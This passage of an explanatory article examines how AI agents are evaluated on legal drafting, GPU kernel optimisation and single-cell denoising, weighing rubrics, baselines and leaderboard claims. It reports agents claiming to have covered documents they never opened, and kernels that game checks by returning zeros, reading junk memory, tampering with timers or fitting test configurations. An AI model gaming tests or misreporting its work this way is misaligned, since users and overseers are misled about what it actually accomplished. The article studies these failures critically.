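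Newer benchmarks instead use rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain, and a grader checks the answer against each item. PLawBench, a Chinese benchmark from 2026, uses rubrics for advice to the public, case analysis and document drafting. PRBench, from the data company Scale AI, uses them for professional questions in finance and law. Both are closer to a lawyer's work than charge prediction is, because an answer can use any wording and has to deal with several issues at once.

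The Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), from the legal AI company Harvey, goes further by making each task a matter, the lawyers' word for a piece of work for a client. The agent gets source documents and instructions for what to produce, such as a memo, a marked-up contract or a table of deadlines. It has to find the relevant facts, apply the law and deliver the files in the right form. The matters cover 24 practice areas.

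### How a draft can meet 95% of the criteria and fail

LAB counts a matter as passed only if the agent meets every criterion in the rubric. In an invented example, a lawyer whose client wants to buy a company asks an agent for a memo on the risks in the company's contracts. The memo meets 57 of the rubric's 60 criteria, or 95%. It identifies the parties, summarises the contracts, explains the tax position and flags a pending lawsuit. But it doesn't mention a clause that lets the main supplier end its contract unless it is notified within 30 days of a sale, gives a liability cap as $2.5 million instead of $5.2 million, and leaves out the list of required consents that the lawyer asked for. The memo fails under LAB's rule, and a client who relied on it could lose the supplier.

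Geng and Liu defend the rule by arguing that a memo without a material deadline or a requested document is incomplete. But the rule can be too harsh. It treats a missing heading the same as a missing deadline if both are in the rubric, and it gives an agent no credit for improving from 60% of the criteria to 95%. A lawyer who plans to check and finish the draft would find the 95% draft much more useful.

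A benchmark with longer rubrics will also report fewer full passes for the same quality of work. If an agent meets each criterion with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing a matter with k criteria is p^k. At 95% per criterion, it would pass 36% of matters with 20 criteria but only 5% of those with 60. At 99%, it would pass 82% and 55%.

An agent's failures on different criteria are not independent. Geng and Liu ran agents through LAB 12,510 times, using several harnesses and models. They then added Parthenon, their own framework of legal checklists, reference data and checking tools, to three of these systems. Without Parthenon, the best of the three met about 83% of the criteria. If its failures were independent, it would almost never pass a matter with 60 criteria. But the strongest system without Parthenon passed about one matter in eight, so its failures must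 have been concentrated in some matters.

About two thirds of the failures fell into five groups: missing facts, wrong numbers or dates, misuse of legal rules, documents in the wrong form, and gaps in coverage. The proportions were similar in all 24 practice areas. Agents sometimes claimed to have covered documents they had never opened. Charge prediction could not reveal any of these weaknesses, because the facts fit on a page and the model only has to name a crime.

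With Parthenon, the share of criteria that the three systems met rose by 13.8, 10.2 and 7.4 points, to 82.0%, 89.9% and 90.2%. The number of fully passed matters roughly tripled for two of the weaker systems, but from a very low base: from 14 to 42 for one and from 47 to 137 for the other. Geng and Liu were testing their own product, and the gains are harder to interpret because Parthenon may contain a separate procedure for every matter in the benchmark. It has 1,251 written procedures for different kinds of matter, exactly a tenth of the 12,510 runs. Geng and Liu forbid the procedures from containing facts or rubric phrases from the matters that led to them, which prevents simple copying, but a procedure can still fit one matter unusually well. The most convincing test would therefore use matters for which no procedure exists.

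More recent scores come from another company with a system to sell. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), published in November, compares its tuned version of an open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with two widely used commercial ones. The best result for each was:

| Benchmark and measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Noeri's tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench, finance and law: rubric score | 55.4% | 40.2% | 66.0% |
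| Harvey LAB v1.0: matters passed in full | 18.5% | 7.7% | 40.5% |

The gap between the two rows partly reflects the scoring rules, since PRBench gives partial credit and LAB does not. The PRBench scores also mix finance with law. The LAB scores have standard errors of 1.5 to 2.9 points, so Noeri's model leads on LAB by far more than chance would produce. Noeri says its gains hold on tasks the models had never seen.

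These figures can't be combined with Geng and Liu's to show progress between June and November. Claude Opus 5.5's standard error on LAB, 2.8 points from a single run, is consistent with a test of about 190 matters, while Geng and Liu used the whole benchmark. The models and harnesses also differed. In both sets of results, widely used models without special tuning for legal work failed to complete most matters in full.

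### Language models as graders

Lawyers can't practically check thousands of drafts against dozens of criteria each, so a language model usually reads each draft and decides whether it meets each criterion. The model is the verifier in the loop that SIA uses, but it can be wrong, unlike a program that matches labels.

The obvious way to test a grader is to have lawyers mark a sample of the same drafts and see how often the two agree. The raw percentage can be misleading. Suppose the lawyers find that 80% of criteria are met. A grader that approves everything will agree with them 80% of the time without having read a word. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

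κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

Kappa is 0 for the grader that approves everything. For a grader that approves 80% of criteria, as the lawyers do, and agrees with them on 90%, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, and kappa is 0.69. It is useful to compare a grader's agreement with lawyers to the agreement between two lawyers who mark the same drafts independently, since lawyers also differ over whether a memo has dealt with a risk adequately. Once a grader agrees with lawyers as often as they agree with one another, this kind of test can show little further improvement.

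When a draft must meet every criterion to pass, even a small rate of grading errors can greatly change the pass rate. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that a draft meets. A perfect draft with 60 criteria would then pass only 55% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. With 2% wrong rejections, it would pass 30% of the time. Wrong approvals raise the pass rate, because a draft with one serious omission passes if the grader misses it. A full-pass rate of 40% could therefore considerably understate or overstate the quality of the work. The average share of criteria met is much less sensitive, since a 1% rate of wrong rejections lowers it by at most one percentage point.

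Language models also have known biases as graders. They tend to give higher marks to longer answers, a confident tone and text from models like themselves. When they compare two answers side by side, the order can affect the verdict. Rubrics reduce some of these biases. The order no longer matters if the grader marks each draft separately, and style is less likely to affect the answer to "Does the memo state the 30-day notice period?" than to "Is this a good memo?" Length can still help an agent, because a longer draft has more chances to satisfy a criterion. However, Geng and Liu found that longer drafts did not generally score better in their experiments, which is somewhat reassuring about LAB. Criteria that call for judgement, such as whether the advice is practical, remain more exposed to bias.

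The main argument for rubrics is that the alternatives miss most of what matters in legal work. An exact-match test can be perfectly reliable but measure only whether an agent can name a charge. A rubric written by lawyers can cover the deadline, the amount, the legal authority and the recommendation, and accept any wording that gets these right. Unlike a single score, it also shows where a draft went wrong. A slightly noisy measure of a whole memo is therefore more useful than an exact measure of charge prediction for judging whether an agent can help in a law firm.

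However good the grader is, a rubric covers only what its writers decided in advance a good answer should contain. An agent gets no credit for spotting a real risk they overlooked, and it may lose nothing for adding a false statement that no criterion covers, though a lawyer would care about both.

These weaknesses become more serious when a system optimises for the rubric score, as Parthenon and Noeri's system do. Rubric graders allow automatic optimisation of work such as drafting, which has no exact verifier, but scores can then rise because the system exploits the grader's errors as well as because the drafts improve. Geng and Liu guard against one form of this by hiding the rubric from the drafting agent and removing rubric text from the feedback that guides changes to the framework. This makes the criteria hard to copy, but the framework can still learn habits that the grader rewards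 and lawyers would not, such as covering every conceivable issue at length. To detect this, lawyers could mark a random sample of drafts from before and after the optimisation, without knowing which is which. If the grader's scores rise by ten points and the lawyers' by only four, the other six probably come from exploiting the grader's errors.

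## GPU kernels: what a measured speedup shows

To score a GPU kernel, a program compares its output with the correct numbers and times how long it takes to run, so nobody has to judge the wording as they would with a legal memo. The measured time depends on the inputs, the processor and the compiler as well as the kernel itself, and the speedup also depends on the baseline used for comparison.

A graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of arithmetic units that work at the same time. A kernel is a program that runs on them to carry out an operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Most AI developers use PyTorch, a library with ready-made kernels for common operations. PyTorch normally runs these kernels one after another, and each reads its input from the GPU's memory and writes its result back there. Moving the data often takes longer than the arithmetic. A specialist can save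 much of that time by fusing several operations into one kernel, so the intermediate results stay on the chip.

An agent improves a kernel by trial and error. It writes the code, compiles it, runs it on test inputs and compares the results with those of a slow but trusted reference program. Small differences are acceptable because computers round numbers. If the results match, the agent times the kernel and plans the next version. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the chip maker AMD, runs each kernel 10 times to warm up the processor and then times 100 more runs. It times only kernels that compile and give correct results.

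### The TriMul calculation

TriMul, short for triangle multiplicative update, is a step in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. For a protein with N amino acids, AlphaFold keeps an N by N table with a list of numbers, called channels, for every pair. TriMul updates the entry for each pair, i and j, using their entries with every third amino acid, k, which forms a triangle with them. This is useful because if i and j are both close to k, they can't be far from each other.

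GPU MODE, a community of kernel programmers, made TriMul the subject of a public contest. Its reference code first rescales each entry and derives two new lists from it, L and R. The central step is

out(i, j, d) = Σₖ L(i, k, d) × R(j, k, d)

where d is the channel. The code then rescales the result, multiplies it by a set of numbers between 0 and 1, and applies a final transformation.

A protein with N amino acids has N² pairs, and each pair needs a sum of N products, so the work for each channel grows with N³. With 1,024 amino acids and 128 channels, the central step takes 137 billion multiplications. Doubling the protein's length increases that number eightfold.

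Within each channel, the central step is an ordinary matrix multiplication, which Nvidia's cuBLAS library already does very efficiently. The kernel that Yuksekgonul and colleagues found with their system, TTT-Discover, uses cuBLAS for this step. It saves time by fusing the smaller operations before and after the multiplication and by storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The contest's organisers reviewed the kernel and found its strategy similar to the best human entries', "but executed on better". They also warned that the 16-bit numbers, which the contest allows, could make the results unstable in full workloads.

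Hebbar and colleagues attribute the difficulty of TriMul to its "triangular sparsity structure". The contest's calculation has no such structure, since the reference code goes through every i, j and k. The description may just be a mistake, but it raises some doubt about whether they timed the same calculation.

### The record that SIA beat

SIA's kernel took 1,017 microseconds on an Nvidia H100, which Hebbar and colleagues compare with 1,161 for TTT-Discover's kernel, a 12.4% reduction. But two other AI systems had reported faster kernels than TTT-Discover's in February 2026, three months before they published. *Aster* (2026) reported 1,114 microseconds and *K-Search* (2026) reported 1,030. SIA's runtime is 1.3% shorter than K-Search's.

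Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists more times dated April 2026. Its *GPU Kernel Optimization on TriMul GPUMode Ranking* has an entry of 1,140 by Zeyu Shen, ahead of TTT-Discover. An AI system called SimpleTES has a time of 1,122, but only in Wizwand's *GPU Kernel Optimization on TriMul Local Triton 3.6.0*, which lists rival kernels timed in one software environment and is not part of the contest ranking. Most of these kernels are written in the language Triton, and 3.6.0 is a version of its compiler. The April date probably shows when someone collected the results, because Wizwand gives the same date for the older human record of 1,371.

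The times from a shared environment are more useful than the ranking for comparing kernels. Together with Wizwand's page for Triton 3.4.0, they show how much the results depend on the set-up (all times are in microseconds):

| Kernel | Reported time | Triton 3.4.0 | Triton 3.6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier human record | 1,371 | 1,394 | 1,345 |
| TTT-Discover | 1,161 | 1,229 | 1,164 |
| Zeyu Shen | 1,140 | 1,293 | 1,131 |
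| Aster | 1,114 | 1,232 | 1,212 |
| K-Search | 1,030 | 1,169 | 1,154 |
| SimpleTES | | 1,137 | 1,122 |
| SIA | 1,017 | | |

K-Search's kernel took 12% longer under Triton 3.6.0 than its developers had reported, a difference about as large as SIA's claimed lead. Shen's kernel was slower than TTT-Discover's under one compiler version and faster under the other. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) timed the TTT-Discover kernel at 1,262 microseconds under the older Triton 3.3.1, while Wizwand's page for the H200, a newer Nvidia processor, gives 1,064. None of these comparisons includes SIA's kernel, so its time of 1,017 microseconds could be a real record or partly the result of a favourable set-up.

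It is also unclear whether SIA's time covers the same inputs. The contest ranks kernels by the geometric mean of their times over a fixed set of input shapes (different table sizes and numbers of channels). The geometric mean of n times is the nth root of their product. For example, times of 200, 1,000 and 8,000 microseconds have a geometric mean of about 1,170, so the time for one shape can be far from the mean. Hebbar and colleagues list only a "fixed input shape" for TriMul. If they timed a single shape, their 1,017 and the contest's 1,161 measure different things. But they may have meant the contest's fixed set, since they reuse much of TTT-Discover's software.

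Running all the kernels through the contest's evaluator on one machine would settle both questions. *EurekAgent* (2026) did this after the contest had closed. The researchers downloaded the top entries and timed every kernel on the same A100 in ten rounds, shuffling the order each time. Their best kernel was about 4.3% faster than the best contest entry and 10.8% faster than TTT-Discover's.

### The choice of baseline

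Even an accurate time can produce very different speedups. *Optimizing AlphaFold's Triangle Multiplicative Update*, a programmer's account of the contest, gives a time of 10,154 microseconds for the plain PyTorch reference on an H100 and 4,201 for a tuned PyTorch version. If SIA used the same inputs, its kernel has all of these speedups at once:

| Baseline | Time in microseconds | SIA's speedup |
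|---|---|---|
| SIA's first kernel | 14,260 | 14.0× |
| Plain PyTorch | 10,154 | 10.0× |
| Tuned PyTorch | 4,201 | 4.1× |
| Earlier human record | 1,371 | 1.35× |
| TTT-Discover | 1,161 | 1.14× |
| K-Search | 1,030 | 1.01× |

SIA's first kernel was apparently slower than plain PyTorch, and so was the best kernel it found by changing only the harness, which ran in 12,483 microseconds. Much of the 14-fold speedup therefore only brought SIA up to the speed of code that any PyTorch user already has.

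The right baseline depends on the claim. A biologist who runs plain PyTorch would get a tenfold speedup on this step, though a smaller one on the whole program. A claim to have advanced kernel engineering needs a comparison with the best existing kernel, which for common operations often comes from a vendor's library. *KernelArc* (2026) describes its own matrix multiplication results as a deliberately favourable case, in which a human-written guide had already identified the route to a fast kernel, and not as evidence that generated kernels generally beat vendor libraries.

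### Benchmarks with many kernels

TriMul is one calculation, so a record on it shows little about an agent's general skill with kernels. *KernelBench* (2025) covers far more, with 250 tasks at three levels: single operations, short combinations and whole neural networks. The agent gets PyTorch code and has to write something faster that gives the same results. The main measure is fast_p, the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. If an agent's kernels for four tasks are all correct and run at 0.8, 1.1, 1.5 and 3 times PyTorch's speed, its fast_1 is 75% and its fast_2 is 25%. A very large speedup on one task can't dominate fast_p, but the measure doesn't distinguish between kernels 1.1 and 1.9 times as fast unless researchers report it for a value of p between those speeds.

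Recent models can write correct kernels for most simple tasks but speed up fewer of them. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) tested five model configurations on 56 problems from KernelBench's first level. The best wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of the problems and achieved independently verified speedups on 22, with a median of 1.235×. The best model with downloadable weights wrote correct kernels for 30.4% and achieved three verified speedups. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), a later benchmark, 46.6% of all correct kernels were slower than plain PyTorch.

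PyTorch is also a moving baseline, since an update can make it faster and lower every agent's score. Nvidia's *SOL-ExecBench* therefore measures how close a kernel comes to the fastest time the hardware could possibly allow, which it calls the speed of light. The score for one input shape is

S = (t_b − t_sol) / ((t_k − t_sol) + (t_b − t_sol))

where t_k is the kernel's time, t_b is the time of an optimised PyTorch baseline and t_sol is the hardware limit. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one at the limit scores 1. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 10, a kernel that takes 40 scores 90/(30 + 90), or 0.75.

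The benchmark has 235 problems from 124 real AI models, with 3,957 input shapes in all, and runs on Nvidia's B200. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, describe an Amazon system that led all three boards it entered on November 11, 2026:

| Board | Problems | Mean score | Speedup over baseline | Speedup at the hardware limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 94 | 0.823 | 4.04× | about 10× |
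| Fused operations | 82 | 0.819 | 3.62× | about 10× |
| Low-precision arithmetic | 33 | 0.910 | 9.19× | about 38× |

CompoundingKernel scores highest on low-precision arithmetic, even though its kernels reach only about a quarter of the maximum speed there, compared with roughly 40% on single operations. The score is higher because it measures how much time a kernel saves. If the baseline takes 38 units of time and the limit is 1, a kernel that takes 4 saves 34 of the possible 37 units, but a perfect kernel would still be four times as fast.

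The lead is also fragile. Other teams had overtaken CompoundingKernel on two of the boards just days before, and it regained first place by making more of its kernels public. In the separate rankings for individual problems, it was first on 89 of 209 and in the top ten on 193, so it leads the boards by doing well on almost every problem.

CompoundingKernel runs a separate search for every problem, using the same method and an unchanged model, Claude Opus 5.5. Its results across these problems are stronger evidence for a method than a single TriMul record, although they all come from kernel writing. To test which parts of their method help, Qu and colleagues had either a language model or a fixed rule choose the next kernel to improve, with the same amount of time for each. The model did better on 35 of 38 problems. Per attempt, its choices were about as good as the rule's, but it made 2.4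 times as many correct attempts.

*JustGoal* (2026) found that agents with simple harnesses, given only a goal, could write faster kernels than experts. A developer who credits a complex harness with a fast kernel should therefore show that the same model writes slower kernels without it.

Performance on SOL-ExecBench doesn't show how close agents come to the hardware limit elsewhere. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six coding agents on 30 operations and 440 input shapes from production systems, and in July they reached at most about 10% of the limit. Its tasks and hardware differ from those of SOL-ExecBench, and CompoundingKernel ran over a thousand agent sessions at once.

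The Amazon team's results also show how the baseline affects a measured speedup. On one day in November, its kernels were 11.2 times as fast as code from PyTorch's compiler, but 4.47 times as fast as the official baseline. The compiled code took about 2.11 times as long to run as that baseline. The team's processors also ran at a higher clock speed than the benchmark's, which made its kernels look faster by the remaining factor of 1.19.

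### New inputs and new processors

Programs often give a kernel inputs that the agent never saw. KernelBench can't show whether the kernel still works on such inputs, because each task on its first level has a fixed input shape, as *AKG kernel Agent* (2025) notes. AgentKernelArena tests this directly. In 148 of its 196 tasks, the agent has to speed up a Triton kernel. In another 24, it has to speed up a kernel written in HIP, AMD's programming language for GPUs, and in the remaining 24 it has to write a new HIP kernel based on PyTorch code.

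Younesian and colleagues let the agents see several input shapes for each task. After the agents had finished, they tried eight new ones, including very small and very large inputs, awkward sizes such as 131, and shapes from real AI models. They counted a failure only if the original program could handle the new input and the agent's kernel could not. The ranges below cover eight combinations of agent and model:

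| Task | Best mean speedup | Best geometric mean | Correct on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a HIP kernel | 6.69× | 3.31× | 93.6–100% |
| Improve a Triton kernel | 2.13× | 1.31× | 90.9–99.4% |
| Write a HIP kernel from PyTorch | 6.89× | 4.64× | 59.7–90.3% |

The two speedup columns differ because a few very large gains can raise an ordinary mean much more than a geometric mean. If nine kernels don't improve and a tenth becomes 12 times as fast, the mean speedup is 2.1× and the geometric mean is 1.28×, close to the Triton results. The typical Triton kernel therefore improved far less than the mean of 2.13×.

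Agents that improved an existing kernel mostly kept it working on new inputs. Those that wrote one from scratch often built in assumptions about the sizes they had seen. Younesian and colleagues also calculated how much of the speedup disappeared:

gap = (speedup on seen inputs − speedup on new inputs) / speedup on seen inputs

A fall from 2× to 1.5× is a gap of 25%. For Triton kernels, the average gap was below 10% in either direction, and some sets of HIP kernels had larger speedups on the new inputs than on the old ones. But the calculation leaves out tasks where the kernel failed, so it misses the most serious losses. One of the competing models, Claude Opus 4.6, also devised the new inputs, and a different model or a human might have found harder ones.

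According to AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026), a normal run of AgentKernelArena does not test kernels on new inputs, and users have to start that test themselves. A score from the benchmark therefore does not guarantee that the test was run.

Changing the processor is another test of transfer. TTT-Discover's lead on TriMul carried over from the H100, the only processor used in the search, to three others:

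| Processor | Best human entry in microseconds | TTT-Discover in microseconds | Cut in runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,371 | 1,161 | 15% |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,532 | 2,198 | 51% |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,039 | 914 | 12% |
| AMD MI300X | 2,516 | 1,556 | 38% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that when the target processor differed from the one used in the search, they timed a shortlist of kernels on the target and picked the fastest. The results therefore show that the search found designs that work well on several processors, but not that one kernel, chosen in advance, would win on all of them. TTT-Discover did less well in a second GPU MODE contest, where the task was a step in running DeepSeek's language models on the MI300X. It searched on an Nvidia H200 because MI300X processors were hard to get. Its best kernel took 1,669 microseconds in one of three tests, against 1,654 for the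 best human entry, and didn't clearly beat that entry in any of them.

Other kernels' speedups vary more between processors. KernelBenchX divided each correct kernel's best speedup on any processor by its worst. The median ratio was 2.15, and the highest was 21.4. On Nvidia's A100, 18% of correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76% on Nvidia's L20.

Kernels that work individually can also fail when combined. In *FastKernels* (2026), agents wrote fast kernels for large components of AI models and for the smaller operations inside them. When the researchers combined the generated parts, 26 of 71 large components that had beaten production code no longer gave correct results.

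### Kernels tuned to the test

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) tested transfer more strictly than Younesian and colleagues did. It used 22 tasks on an Apple M1 Pro processor, ten of them scientific calculations from the earlier *Metal-Sci* (2026) and twelve from cryptography. Each task had a few configurations for the search and one held-out configuration that differed in size, mathematical setting or data distribution.

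In each round, a language model proposed a new version of the kernel. The system kept it if it was correct on all the search configurations and faster on average. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final kernel once on the held-out configuration. Three models completed 65 such searches, 53 of which produced a kernel at least 5% faster than the starting one. On the held-out configuration, 16 of those 53 kernels gave wrong results or failed to beat the starting kernel by 5%.

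Gallego traced the cause of each failure, and some of the losses were very large:

| Calculation | Speedup in the search | Speedup on held-out configuration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck (cryptography) | 8.14× | 0.90× | Separate fast code for the case in the search |
| Fourier transform | 2.95× | 0.23× | Fast code only for the sizes in the search |
| Binary-field multiplication | 2.10× | 0.34× | New code overloads the chip in a heavier setting |
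| Sorting data into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× | Method suited only to evenly spread data |
| Cryptographic lookup check | 36.5× | Wrong results | Incorrect constant in code that the search never ran |
| Number-theoretic transform | 1.40× | 1.01× | Starting kernel already near the hardware limit |

In nine of the 16 cases, the kernel was tuned to the search configurations and slow elsewhere. Two kernels gave wrong results on the held-out configuration, and three used a method that suited only the kind of data or sizes in the search. In the last two cases, as in the final row of the table, there was almost nothing left to gain. Excluding those two, 14 of 53 apparent wins (26%) had a real fault.

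The models received detailed feedback on the search configurations and worked on those, without being told to exploit the test. Tuning a kernel to known sizes can be reasonable. Engineers do it when a program only uses those sizes, and the TriMul contest publishes its shapes in advance. But the instructions in Gallego's tasks called for kernels that would work across configurations, and a user who relied on the 8.14× result would have ended up with a slower program.

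The 30% failure rate could easily be higher or lower with other tasks. With 53 wins, its margin of error is about 12 points either way, and Gallego ran each pair of task and model only once, on a single type of chip. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, one gave the same result, one failed in the same way with different code, and one didn't produce its original win.

Some wins also passed the held-out test for the wrong reason. The descriptions of three tasks accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and in four cases models wrote special code for it. When Gallego repeated the searches without that information, the special code disappeared, and in one case the held-out speedup fell from 2.31× to 0.68×. Hiding the configuration is not enough if it is easy to guess, for example because cryptographers use only a few standard sizes.

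Gallego also proves that success on a few configurations guarantees very little. Suppose a kernel's score is an average over N randomly chosen configurations, each scored within a range of width B, and the search receives k bits of feedback. With probability 1 − β, the measured score exceeds the true average by no more than

r = B × √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N)

If a search runs for ten rounds and the only feedback in each is whether the new kernel is better, it receives ten bits in total. With three configurations and β at 5%, r is then 1.33B, which is wider than the range of possible scores, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing r to 0.1B would take about 530 configurations. This is a worst case, and most of the kernels in the study did transfer, but it explains why a separate test is much more informative than rechecking the search scores.

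### Fast times without the work

A kernel can also score well without doing the calculation. To allow for rounding, KernelBench's correctness check accepts errors up to a fixed limit. Agarwal and colleagues found that on 4 of 60 problems the correct answers are so close to zero that a program returning only zeros passes. A better check would set the allowed error in proportion to the size of the answers, or use inputs that produce larger answers.

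Wafer, a company that develops kernel-writing agents, describes in *Reward hacking in LLM-generated kernels* (2026) a kernel with an apparent 104× speedup. The kernel was reading meaningless data from memory but passed the company's checks. Wafer caught the problem after adding a test of whether a kernel gives the same results each time it runs.

A kernel can also look faster than it is because the processor's clock speed has risen, or because data from an earlier run are still in the chip's fast memory. SOL-ExecBench fixes the clock speed, clears that memory, runs each kernel in a separate process and scans the code for known tricks. According to Qu and colleagues, the benchmark's developers rejected 589 (14.5%) of their own agents' submissions for exploiting the scoring.

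Public contests have the same problem. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat* describes entries that interfered with the timer and others with times that the hardware could not achieve. The researchers added a filter called KernelGuard to three AMD contests. It combines fixed rules, a test for impossible speeds and a language model that looks for new tricks, and the researchers turn the model's most reliable findings into further rules. The share of submissions identified as cheating fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998). Some of the fall could be due to changes in who was competing, and neither figure includes undetected cheating.

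Stricter checks sometimes mean accepting a slower kernel. One kernel from CompoundingKernel passed on every official input shape and was 1.62 times as fast as the baseline, but it failed on extreme values that the Amazon team had added to its own tests. The team replaced it with a kernel that handled those values but ran at about half the baseline's speed.

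## Biology: cleaning single-cell data and carrying out research tasks

The benchmark behind SIA's biology result makes its answer key from the same noisy data that the agent has to clean, because there is no reference for the true gene activity of a living cell. A GPU kernel, by contrast, can be checked against a reference program that gives the right numbers.

### Why the counts are noisy

A cell uses a gene by copying it into molecules of messenger RNA. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these molecules, gene by gene, in thousands of separate cells. The laboratory tags each molecule it captures to avoid counting copies of the same molecule twice. The result is a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. The benchmark's pancreas dataset has 1,937 cells and 15,502 genes.

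Single-cell sequencing captures only a fraction of the RNA molecules in each cell. If each molecule has a 10% chance of capture, a gene with five molecules in a cell has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of showing up as zero. A zero can therefore mean that the gene is inactive or that sequencing missed its molecules. Denoising means estimating the true level of each gene in each cell. A good method saves money because sequencing more deeply to get cleaner data is expensive.

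### Making an answer key

The task belongs to Open Problems, a set of public benchmarks for single-cell analysis that Luecken, Gigante and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defining and benchmarking open problems in single-cell analysis*. Because the benchmark has no true values to compare against, it randomly divides the observed molecules into a training set and a test set (Lewis, Gigante and Cannoodt, *Denoising*). If a cell has ten molecules of a gene, six might go into the training set and four into the test set. The method receives only the training counts, and the benchmark compares its estimates with the test counts.

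A method can't score well by reproducing the random noise in the training counts, because the test counts have different random noise. But both sets come from the same captured molecules, so if the laboratory captures a gene unusually badly, its counts are too low in both, and a method isn't penalised for leaving that error in place.

The benchmark uses two metrics. For the mean squared error, it rescales each cell to a total of 10,000 molecules, replaces every value x with log(1 + x), and averages the squared differences between the estimates and the test counts. The Poisson loss treats an estimate λ as the expected number of molecules and measures how badly it fits the test count x:

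loss = λ − x ln λ

With an estimate of 0.1, the Poisson loss is 0.1 if the test count is 0 and 2.4 if it is 1. Doubling every estimate in one cell changes the Poisson loss but not the mean squared error, where the rescaling cancels the doubling.

Both metrics are then put on a common scale:

scaled score = (L₀ − L) / (L₀ − L₁)

where L is the method's loss, L₀ is the loss from leaving the training data unchanged, and L₁ is the loss from copying the test counts. On the pancreas data, L₀ and L₁ for the Poisson loss are 0.2576 and 0.0317, so a loss of 0.0385 gives a scaled score of 0.97. The overall score is the average of the two scaled scores. No honest method can expect to reach 1, because the test counts are noisy too and even the true gene levels would not match them.

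### How MAGIC fills the gaps

MAGIC, a widely used method from 2018, replaces each value in the table of counts, X, with a weighted average over similar cells. It compares the cells' gene activity to build a table of weights, P, in which each cell's weights add up to 1. Repeating the averaging t times gives PᵗX.

Suppose cells A, B and C have 0, 5 and 20 molecules of one gene, and MAGIC uses these weights:

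| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| New value for A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| New value for B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| New value for C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

After one step the values are 2, 4.5 and 18.5, and after two they are 3, 4.9 and 17.1. The zero in cell A has become a small positive number, which is sensible if A resembles B and the laboratory missed molecules that were in A. With many more steps, all three values approach 8.3, and the real difference between C and the other two disappears. Much of tuning MAGIC is choosing the number of steps and neighbours so that it removes noise but keeps real differences between cells.

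### What the AI systems added

Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave TTT-Discover the code for MAGIC and let it search for a better program on the pancreas data. They then scored the result on two held-out datasets, human blood cells (PBMC) and mouse lung cells (Tabula):

| Method | Score on PBMC | Score on Tabula |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, usual order of normalisation | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| MAGIC, reversed order | 0.64 | 0.64 |
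| Best of 25,600 attempts, no training | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.71 | 0.73 |

This is a better test than a single score on the pancreas data, because the gain held when the tissue changed and, for the lung cells, when the species changed too. But the gain is modest. Normalisation corrects for some cells yielding more molecules than others. Changing when MAGIC normalises the data raises its score by 0.22 on PBMC and 0.24 on Tabula, about three times as much as TTT-Discover then added. Luecken and colleagues likewise report that denoising methods work best with non-standard preprocessing.

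TTT-Discover's instructions told it that the order of normalisation matters and which order works best, so it did not have to discover this. Most of the remaining gain was possible without training the model. OpenEvolve, which searches with an unchanged model, scored within 0.01 and 0.02 of TTT-Discover with the same number of attempts, even though many of its attempts reached the length limit before producing an answer.

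MAGIC is not always the best baseline either. In a newer trial version of the benchmark with 17 datasets, Lewis and colleagues rank CellMapper and DCA ahead of it on mean squared error. The Poisson results in that version need repair before they can be used, because the benchmark's automatic checks flag every scaled Poisson score as outside the range between the two controls.

### SIA's scores of 0.240 and 0.289

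SIA's denoising scores are not directly comparable with TTT-Discover's, which are far higher, because Hebbar and colleagues scored their programs on the pancreas data using only the scaled mean squared error. The choice of metric can change a score substantially. On the same data, MAGIC's output scores about 0.24 on mean squared error alone, but its score would be about 0.61 when combined with its Poisson loss score of about 0.97.

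The 0.240 that SIA had to beat appears to be MAGIC's score. Hebbar and colleagues name MAGIC as the previous best, and the figure matches other published numbers. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean squared error of 0.2316 for MAGIC on the pancreas data. The benchmark's chart puts the error without denoising at 0.305, and 1 − 0.2316/0.305 is 0.24. SIA's harness-only stage, which mostly tried different settings for MAGIC, therefore scored about the same as MAGIC had before those changes. The comparison leaves out TTT-Discover's program, which was already public.

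The scale also makes SIA's improvement look larger than it is. The scaled score is 1 minus the method's error as a share of the error without denoising, because copying the test counts gives an error of zero. The first harness scored 0.048, so it was barely better than leaving the data alone. The rise from 0.240 to 0.289 means that the error fell from 76.0% to 71.1% of the error without denoising, a cut of 6.4%. TTT-Discover cut MAGIC's error by roughly a fifth on both of its held-out datasets. The datasets differ, so these cuts aren't directly comparable, but they give no sign that SIA found a better method. Running both programs on all three datasets with both metrics would show which is better.

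### Does rounding encode a biological fact?

A denoising method estimates each gene's expected count in a cell, which can be a fraction, just as the average family can have 1.8 children. The rounding step behind SIA's final gain removes these fractions. If a gene has an expected count of 0.3 in one type of cell and 0.1 in another, rounding turns both into zero and erases a threefold difference. Hebbar and colleagues say that rounding enforces a "biological invariant". Observed counts are always whole and never negative, but expected counts only have to be non-negative.

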